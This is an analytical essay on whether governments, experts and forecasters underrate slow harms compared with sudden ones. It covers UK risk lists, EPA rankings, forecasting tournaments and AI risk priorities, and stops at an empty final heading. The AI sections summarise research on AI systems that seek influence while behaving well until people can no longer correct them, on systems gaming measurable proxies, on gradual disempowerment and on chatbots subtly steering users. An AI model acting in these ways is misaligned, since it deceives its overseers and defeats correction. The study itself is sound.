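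But slow harm also gets relief, much of it from hospitals, and governments spend far more on treating cancer and heart disease than on disaster relief. Counting only disaster budgets makes slow harm look more neglected than it is. It would be more useful to compare what governments spend to prevent each kind of harm with how much harm another pound would prevent, but none of these studies does this.

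### Britain's separate lists

Official lists of risks could make it easier to compare sudden and slow risks, but Britain's don't. In 2023 the government removed chronic risks from its National Risk Register, leaving only acute ones, and said that it would assess chronic risks separately. It then published no equivalent list of chronic risks for nearly two years.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed in July 2025. It lists 26 risks, including fraud and plant pests, under seven themes. It assesses all but one, end-to-end encryption, because officials were still reviewing their analysis of it. It does not score the risks for likelihood or impact, or rank them.

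The government considers chronic risks too "systemic and enduring" for such scores to work well. Instead, officials reviewed existing research, held workshops about possible futures and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

This is a reasonable argument against one kind of score. The register estimates how likely an event is within a few years. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are already happening, so nearly every chronic risk would get the highest likelihood score, and readers could not tell from the scores which was worse. The size of the harm also depends on what governments and companies do over decades, and a single number could make a very uncertain estimate look precise.

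It is a much weaker argument against giving any numbers at all. For example, suppose a flood would cost £10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, but climate change will raise this to 2% within 30 years. The expected cost would then rise from £100 million a year to £200 million. If the register scored the flood at today's probability and the chronic analysis described how climate change makes floods more likely, a minister could read both without learning that the expected cost was going to double. A range, such as £150–300 million a year by the 2050s, would show the uncertainty and still allow comparison with other risks.

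The government's two lists separate events from trends, which doesn't neatly match the difference between sudden and slow harm. The chronic list includes "changes in the nature of terrorism" and threats from other states, although a terrorist attack or an act of sabotage is usually sudden. Separating events from trends makes sense for officials who plan emergency responses, because they respond to events, but it is less useful for a finance minister, who has to pay for both.

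The separation could also help slow risks, which now have their own document and might look unimportant next to a pandemic on a single list designed for emergencies. We would need to see how budgets changed after 2023 to know whether the separation helps or hurts them more. The government's scores can't be used to show whether it ranks slow risks too low.

### What American experts and the public worried about

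In *Unfinished Business* (1987), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to compare very different hazards on common scales. About 75 of its managers and specialists judged each of 31 environmental problems on its risk of causing cancer, other illness, ecological damage and harm to things such as property and recreation. They then compared their judgements with opinion polls and the agency's own priorities.

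The experts and the public disagreed about many risks. The experts were relatively worried about global warming and indoor air pollution, including radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. The public showed little concern about either but was very worried about hazardous waste sites, which the experts considered a medium or low risk. The agency's efforts matched public concern more closely than they matched the experts' rankings.

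Radon and hazardous waste were at opposite ends of public concern, but delay can't explain the difference because both are mostly slow risks. Radon causes lung cancer only after many years, and people who live near a leaking dump chiefly fear cancers and other illnesses that may also take years to develop. So the low concern about radon and global warming, which builds up gradually, is weaker evidence than it first appears that people rank slow risks too low.

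Blame better explains the different responses to waste and radon, because a company dumped the waste, while radon comes from the rock under the house. This fits Friedman's later finding that Americans want to spend more on risks that seem unfair to their victims.

The experts also listed a sudden risk, accidental releases of toxic chemicals, among the relatively serious problems that received little effort from the agency. The public was already very worried about accidents at chemical plants, and a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people less than three years earlier.

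The disagreement also doesn't prove the public was wrong. The experts ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. Waste sites might have ranked low partly because the government was already spending heavily on them. If so, cutting the money could have made them dangerous again. The experts also had poor data on many of the problems and often relied on judgement. A ranking by remaining risk doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good, since the agency had little power over the air in people's homes.

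### Two years or ten?

The World Economic Forum puts slow and sudden risks on the same list. In its 2026 survey, AI ranked 30th for the next two years but 5th for the next ten. As with ecosystem collapse, both ranks can be right because they cover different periods.

Suppose someone expects the following amounts of harm, in whatever units they like.

| Risk | Harm in the next two years | Harm in the next ten years |
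|---|---|---|
| Recession | 50 | 100 |
| AI | 10 | 500 |

This person should put recession first over two years and AI first over ten. They give later harm its full weight, but expect most of the harm from AI to come after the first two years. We would need to know more about what people believe to tell whether their rankings contain an error. For example, someone who expected AI to do 400 of its 500 units of harm by 2028 but still put recession first on the two-year list would be contradicting themselves.

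A more common mistake is probably using the short list for a decision that needs the long one. Suppose a harm will begin in six years, and passing a law and training inspectors to prevent it will take five. A two-year list won't include the harm until year four. A government that waits until then will have its inspectors ready in year nine, three years too late. The two-year list would have been accurate every year, but the government needed one that looked at least five years ahead.

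## Do forecasters misjudge slow harms?

A ranking of risks over the next ten years is partly a forecast, and nobody can check it until the ten years have passed. Forecasting competitions avoid this wait by asking about the near future. Their results show who forecasts well over a few months, but those people may not be the best at forecasting over decades.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares people with AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. A lead that small could easily be luck. A year earlier, people had led by 20 points. In the previous round, Metaculus asked, among other things, how many cars Tesla would deliver between January and March.

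AI systems can therefore forecast the next few months about as well as skilled people can, but the contest doesn't show whether either can forecast cancers in 2060. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also points out that such short-term questions limit what we can conclude. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to play down AI's results. But the same limit applies to its own "superforecasters", who earned the title by doing exceptionally well on questions that mostly covered the next year or two.

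Much larger records also lack forecasts that span decades. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million prediction-market contracts, in which people bet on events, and found that events given a 30% chance, for instance, happened about 30% of the time. But the contracts lasted from hours to years. Despite the overall accuracy, bettors tended to overestimate or underestimate the chances of some highly consequential kinds of event, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

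Even waiting may not settle who was right about a rare disaster. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance of happening this century and another gives it 6%. If it hasn't happened by 2100, the result favours the first forecaster by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.94, which is almost no evidence. About 45 independent questions like this, all without a disaster, would be needed to favour the first forecaster by ten to one.

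Old forecasts are often hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too vague to judge. Open Philanthropy also notes that a precise forecast can become impossible to check if a government stops collecting the relevant statistics. A warning about a slow harm may also turn out wrong because people acted on it.

### Temperature, sea level and famine

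Some climate projections are now old enough to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later observations. Ten were consistent with the observed warming.

The modellers had to predict both how much people would emit and how the climate would respond, and the climate's response was easier to predict decades ahead. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for wrong guesses about emissions and other outside influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated warming by about 50%, largely because he assumed people would emit more methane and ozone-depleting gases than they did. These emissions were lower than he expected partly because of the treaty to protect the ozone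 layer.

Brysse and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* that climate scientists lean towards understatement because they value restraint and worry more about raising a false alarm than about being too cautious. One of their examples is sea level. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected a rise of 18–59 cm by the 2090s, leaving out any future rapid changes in how ice sheets flow because scientists couldn't yet model them well. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but anyone who used only the headline range was in effect counting those changes as zero. The IPCC's next report, in 2013, included some of them and gave 26–82 cm, for a slightly different period.

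Brysse and colleagues chose their cases to support an argument, and the temperature projections don't show the same understatement. Scientists understood how greenhouse gases warm the planet much better than they understood how ice sheets break up. Understatement may therefore be most likely when analysts know that a process exists but can't quantify it, which is a common problem with slow risks.

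The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the opposite error. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions of people in that decade, far fewer than he predicted. Farmers were already adopting new varieties of wheat and rice that gave much larger harvests. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

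In 1980 the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether resources would become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If their total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher in 1990, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the metals lost more than half their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

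The result of the bet, famous as a defeat for pessimism, depended heavily on the starting date. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that Ehrlich would have won in about six in ten of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Metal prices are also a poor measure of harm. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare instead.

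### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

People remember predictions like Ehrlich's because they were so wrong, which makes them a poor sample. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* praises the psychologist Philip Tetlock and three co-authors for scoring a whole set of old forecasts instead of picking out striking ones. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997.

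Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including successful secessions. Tetlock chose cases where change was plausible, such as Pakistan for nuclear weapons and Ukraine for borders, because predicting obvious outcomes, such as Iceland not building a bomb, takes no skill.

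The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a formula that always predicts the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecast | How often change occurred | Formula's score | Non-experts' score | Experts' score |
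|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forecasters' scores got worse over longer periods, but so did the formula's, because changes became more common and so harder to rule out. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the formula's over five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower over 25. The nuclear experts' error was still half the formula's over 25 years.

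Expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. For countries that did go nuclear within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that didn't. The subject made more difference here than an extra 20 years, since the figure was 97% for nuclear experts looking 25 years ahead but only 86% for border forecasts looking five years ahead.

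Over 25 years, the forecasters' average nuclear forecast was about 6 percentage points too high, and their average border forecast was about 3 points too low. Tetlock and colleagues had expected nuclear experts to exaggerate the danger because that would make their field look more important, but the experts overestimated it less than non-experts did. When experts thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

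One of the mistakes is specific to long periods. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A steady risk of 10% every five years therefore adds up to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Forecasters who began with 10% or more usually raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this. That habit alone would make people underestimate distant risks. But the average 25-year nuclear forecast was too high, because other errors raised it by more than this habit lowered it. The formula also assumes a constant risk, which a forecaster may have good reason to doubt.

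The study is small and depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They also had to give probabilities in steps of 10 points, which rounded many small risks to zero. The experts still had an advantage when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, the alternative history they considered most plausible.

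In 1997 nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while non-experts gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if somebody had, even though neither group's evidence or forecasts would have been different. We can't tell from one outcome whether the experts understood the risk better or were lucky.

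### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to learn more about forecasts that can't be scored for decades. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about disasters by 2100. Participants could earn money for persuading others as well as for being accurate, according to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

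The table gives each group's median estimate for the period up to 2100. The experts' figures for each cause come from specialists in that subject. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
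| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The experts may have known more about their subjects, but people who already worried about extinction were probably more likely to join. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement pays unusual attention to such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

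The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of such small probabilities. In a public survey for the same project, people estimated the probability of extinction to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. An FRI employee thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, but even a tenfold change in their answers would be as large as most of the gaps between the two groups.

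Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look more for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast. If so, delay makes forecasters less careful, but here it led them to rate a distant danger higher. The worried participants could also have been reasoning well, since someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people would agree with a sceptic about next year and disagree about 2070.

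By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, although both groups made large errors on some subjects.

Superforecasters and experts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters gave the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. One measure was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached that level in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

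Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. So a good short-term record does little to help us choose between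 the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%.

### AI progress since 2025

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who sits on a panel of forecasters that FRI has surveyed since 2025, scored several groups' predictions. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly.

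Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was higher than most of the panel expected, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026.

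A long horizon can't explain these errors. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. An apparent solution came a few months later, and they were about as surprised as people who had made forecasts decades ahead.

Todd gives two reasons for predicting slower AI progress than occurred. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and it was unclear whether this would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread early benchmark scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as significant as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks trivial. This mistake resembles exponential growth bias, which doesn't depend on a long delay.

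Some experts told Alexander that they saw no special problem with forecasts of AI. One argument for their view is that the questions are closely related. If a single unexpected improvement makes AI better at mathematics, programming and science, forecasters will get all three wrong because of one mistake. This is a good reason not to count 20 wrong forecasts as 20 separate failures, but it less convincingly explains why forecasters err in the same direction year after year.

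A forecaster could greatly underestimate how quickly AI would improve on tests of its abilities and still have a reasonable view of its dangers. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

People who forecast AI well may not do as well on other subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Many of its technical predictions came true, such as chatbots turning into agents, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Superforecasters have had their best results in geopolitics and some of their worst in AI.

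### Does a longer delay change the direction of the error?

If delay made forecasters underrate harm, their estimates should fall further below the truth over longer periods. Tetlock's data allow a rough test because the same people forecast the same events over three periods.

| Average forecast minus actual frequency | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | +2 points | 0 | +6 points |
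| Borders | −3 points | −1 point | −3 points |

Neither row falls steadily. Delay made these forecasts less accurate but not consistently too low. An official who relied on them would have ranked some slow risks too high and others too low.

The speed of technical change fits the errors better but doesn't fully explain them. AI advanced faster than forecasters expected, while hydrogen and carbon removal advanced more slowly. In each case forecasters misjudged whether a trend would speed up or slow down. Ehrlich made a similar mistake when he assumed that harvests couldn't grow fast enough. Hansen's projection was wrong for much the same reason, since emissions of some gases fell below their earlier path.

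This pattern comes from a handful of subjects, and none of the records compares the number of people a gradual hazard killed with the number forecast, which is the comparison we would most like to see. FRI's definition of a catastrophe excludes most such hazards. A disease that killed a billion people over 50 years wouldn't count, because it would never kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

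Some recent evidence suggests that experts don't treat more distant risks as negligible. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites an expert estimate of a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. That is roughly 0.07% a year until 2030 and 0.09% a year afterwards, though these figures don't show whether the experts have judged the level of risk correctly.

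Delay has a clearer effect on how long an error lasts. By the end of 2025 Todd had seen enough results to correct both mistakes, and Todd's later forecasts were more accurate. Someone who makes the same mistakes when forecasting cancers in 2060 could repeat them for 30 years. Also asking forecasters about an early indicator, such as how many people will have a chemical in their blood by 2028, would expose some of those errors sooner.

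## Do AI risk priorities show the same pattern?

People who study the dangers of AI often accuse one another of worrying about the wrong ones. Some argue that vivid catastrophes distract people from harm that builds up gradually. Others disagree about whether distant catastrophes distract people from harm AI is already doing, or the other way round.

Several of these complaints could be right at once, because how suddenly a harm happens is separate from how soon it happens. A fraudster who clones a manager's voice to steal $1 million does sudden harm today, while a biased hiring system does gradual harm today. A takeover by a future AI system would be distant but sudden. If people neglect both distant harm and gradual harm, we would expect them to pay the least attention to AI risks that are both.

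### Catastrophes without a decisive event

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a risk of this kind in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure, but much of what people want is hard to measure. For example, a police force can count reported crimes more easily than actual crimes. If the force uses an AI system to lower the count, the system may prevent some crimes at first but later lower the count further by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. Christiano feared that as such systems took over more decisions in business and government, official figures would keep improving while people gradually lost the ability to get what they wanted.

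Christiano also described a failure that ends more suddenly. Some AI systems learn to seek influence, but behave well while people can still correct them. Years later, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes many systems fail at once, and people can't recover because they depend on those systems. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a long decline also ends in a sudden collapse. Both risks would count as sudden if classified by how they end, although the best time to prevent them would be during the slow buildup.

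*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, these threats lose much of their force. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies could ignore its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments do. Each step might look sensible at the time, since a company that replaced its staff with AI would only be cutting its costs.

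If this is right, it weakens the argument that people can adapt to gradual harm once they see it, because they would be losing the tools they would use to adapt, which are strikes, purchases and votes. The main uncertainty is whether legal rights would be enough to protect people whose work nobody needed. If most people owned shares in AI companies and had AI advisers that reliably served their interests, they might keep control without working. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because power in one area can undermine protections in another, as when a rich company lobbies to change the law.

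*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls dangers like these systemic risks, a category that includes mass unemployment and growing dependence on AI. These risks can occur without any single AI system misbehaving, so a developer whose model passes every safety test could still contribute to the harm.

Li and colleagues find a similar gap in how developers test chatbots. Their "trajectory neglect thesis" is that people who assess AI safety underestimate harm that depends on a long history of use. Li and colleagues imagine a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply may be kind and plausible, but over many conversations the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make other views harder to consider.

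They think such harm is hard to see partly because it leaves little to inspect. A tester can copy a dangerous answer and show it to colleagues, but can't do that with a gradual loss of confidence. The cause is also hard to establish, because someone who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because of the isolation. Finally, researchers must decide what to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average may hide harm to a group of users.

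Li and colleagues don't measure how much attention gradual harms receive, so they offer a plausible explanation for neglect but no evidence of it. They accept that repeated use can help people, and cite research in which people felt less lonely after using AI companions. Their argument is most convincing as a warning about testing. A developer who checks thousands of single replies and finds nothing unacceptable has learned little about how a year of use will affect people. Testing whole conversations doesn't solve the problem if the tester judges only the final reply.

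### Does worrying about the future distract from the present?

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated decisions, complained in September 2025 that distant AI scenarios distract from present harms. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, made a similar complaint. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did, such as car crashes, leaks of personal data and biased lending.

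The opposite complaint relies on the fact that some harms are irreversible. The owner of a biased hiring system can withdraw it and compensate the applicants, but nobody could learn from human extinction. Some evidence suggests that companies neglect this danger. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks, graded seven AI companies on how well they had prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Grey and Segerie reproduce the grades, none of which was above a D. But the low grades don't show that attention to present harms was the reason companies were poorly prepared.

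*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, using three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, which is evidence against the idea that dramatic scenarios dominate public concern.

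These results differ from Weber's example of the Argentine farmers, who worried less about politics when they worried more about the climate. But participants could say they were very worried about everything, whereas a government has limited money. Suppose voters rate their worry about biased AI at 8 out of 10 and their worry about an AI catastrophe at 4, and the government divides a budget in proportion. Work on biased AI gets 67% of the money. If worry about catastrophe then rises to 6, that share falls to 57%, although nobody has become less worried about biased AI.

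The experiments also can't show whether legislators and researchers get distracted. One test would be to ask people to divide a fixed budget after they read the headlines. Another would be to check whether legislators abandoned bills on present harms after a surge of news about extinction.

### What experts expect by 2030

If people who know AI well neglect gradual harm, it should rank low when they compare many AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

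The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated the severity of only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

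Assuming no new measures, experts gave three risks the highest average severity, at 3.49: dangerous capabilities (such as skill at deception or designing weapons), weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems). Power centralisation came next at 3.47, followed by false information at 3.44. These differences are too small for the order of the top five to mean much. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

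The researchers did not sort the risks by timing, so the second column below is a rough judgement.

| Risk | How the harm would mostly arrive | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Either way | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Suddenly | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Gradually | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment (AI acting against human goals) | Either way | About 17% | 9% |
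| Environmental harm | Gradually | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Through other risks | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | Gradually | 12.8% | 7% |

The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from a trade-press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. They are less certain than the other figures because the article wrongly names fraud as the experts' most common top concern.

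Before any new measures, dangerous capabilities and weapons are the most likely causes of catastrophe, but power centralisation is nearly as likely to cause one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 16.9–26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1–24.8% for power centralisation. With practical measures, the gap between these two risks shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to one, and environmental harm becomes as likely as dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Inequality and unemployment, another mostly gradual harm, also has an 11% chance of causing one with these measures.

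The researchers suggest that experts may have thought the largest risks were easier to reduce or that work on them had already begun. Larger risks can also fall by more percentage points, which we can partly allow for by comparing percentage reductions. Experts expected practical measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 44%. The same percentage cut would lower power centralisation to 10% and environmental harm to about 9.5%, instead of 11% and 12%. Experts therefore seem to have expected measures against these gradual harms to work slightly less well. But they didn't think all gradual harms were unusually hard to reduce, since they expected the chance of catastrophe from false information to fall by about 45%.

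For a government deciding where to act, how much it can reduce a risk matters more than how much risk remains. Practical measures reduce the risk from dangerous capabilities by about ten points and the risk from environmental harm by five, which favours working on dangerous capabilities if the costs are equal. The researchers did not ask what the measures would cost.

### How the scoring affects the order

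The average severity score treats the five levels as equally spaced, although the number of deaths rises enormously between them. A risk certain to kill 1,000 people would score 4. A risk with a 50% chance of killing over a million people and a 50% chance of only injuring some would score 3.5, the average of 5 and 2. The second risk would rank lower despite killing more than 500 times as many people on average. This may be why false information made the top five and environmental harm did not, even though environmental harm seems to have had the higher chance of causing a catastrophe. If anything, the averages favour likely, moderate harm over unlikely catastrophes.

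Gradual harm can reach the top level, catastrophe, because the threshold doesn't require the losses to come in one event. One expert wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, that would count as a catastrophe even if AI benefited society overall. But the researchers warn that experts may have found it easier to picture a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social change, which could have lowered their ratings of gradual harm.

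The experts may also have been unusually worried about AI, because some volunteered for the study and specialists may be especially concerned about the risks they work on. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, so some averages are much less reliable than others.

Experts in every specialism also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts, tied at 21.6%. At least three of these five risks would do much of their harm gradually, so these experts don't seem to neglect gradual harm in general.

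### What a five-year horizon can explain

The researchers chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to rely on current trends but long enough that AI might change substantially. They thought 10 to 15 years would add too much uncertainty. But five years can be too short to show a gradual harm that is certain to become very large.

Suppose the use of AI causes losses of $5 billion this year, and the losses grow by 30% a year. They would total $45 billion after five years and $213 billion after ten. Now suppose a sudden attack large enough to count as a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year.

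| Chance of causing a catastrophe | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Growing losses | 0% | 100% |
| Sudden attack | 10% | 18% |

The same thing could explain why experts ranked overreliance on AI only 20th for severity. People might become dependent on AI before 2030 but suffer the worst consequences later. One expert expected people to neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, although those years might be their only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. A ranking of harm within five years can't show how soon people must act to prevent later harm. The World Economic Forum's respondents also seem to expect much of AI's harm to come later, since they ranked it far higher as a ten-year risk than as a two-year risk.

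However, the five-year horizon can't fully explain overreliance's low severity ranking, because overreliance rose to eighth when experts chose their main concerns for the same five years. Perhaps the severity scale missed something that worried them, such as emotional dependence, or people who specialise in other risks worry more about overreliance than its own specialists do. Five years was also long enough for experts to rate power centralisation almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks.

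### Which harms trigger company safeguards

AI developers' published safety frameworks give some idea of which harms would lead them to act. The frameworks list dangerous abilities and describe how advanced each must be before a company adds safeguards or holds back a model. The 2025 versions focused on harms that could happen suddenly.

| Document | Main risks covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
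| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI that automates AI research |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | The same weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, misalignment |
| The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | The same weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |

OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds only for risks that met five conditions. One was that people would feel the severe harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Inhaling asbestos would meet this condition even though the illness takes years to appear, because nobody can remove the fibres. Becoming too dependent on a chatbot might not meet it, since many people could recover.

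This is a reasonable way to set priorities if a company knows which harms people can reverse. With a new technology, the company may learn this only after the harm has built up. OpenAI also required the ability behind each risk to be measurable, a difficult requirement to meet for the gradual changes that concern Li and colleagues. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address persuasion through other rules.

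Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions. This threshold covers at least one kind of harm that can build up gradually.

The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess the four risks in the table, but they set their own limits for how much risk is acceptable. They must also look for other large risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so the code can cover gradual harm. It treats a risk as more serious if the risk can develop quickly, but also if it compounds or is hard to reverse.

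None of the four documents sets a specific threshold for unemployment, power centralisation or overreliance. This may be reasonable. A company can test whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, and refuse to release it if it does, but it can't test a model's effect on national unemployment in the same way. If it held the model back, a competitor's model might replace the same workers. The Delphi researchers argue that competition policy and labour protections are better suited to such problems than developers' safety teams. The omission becomes dangerous if governments assume the companies' frameworks cover all the serious risks of AI.

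### When users liked a harmful update

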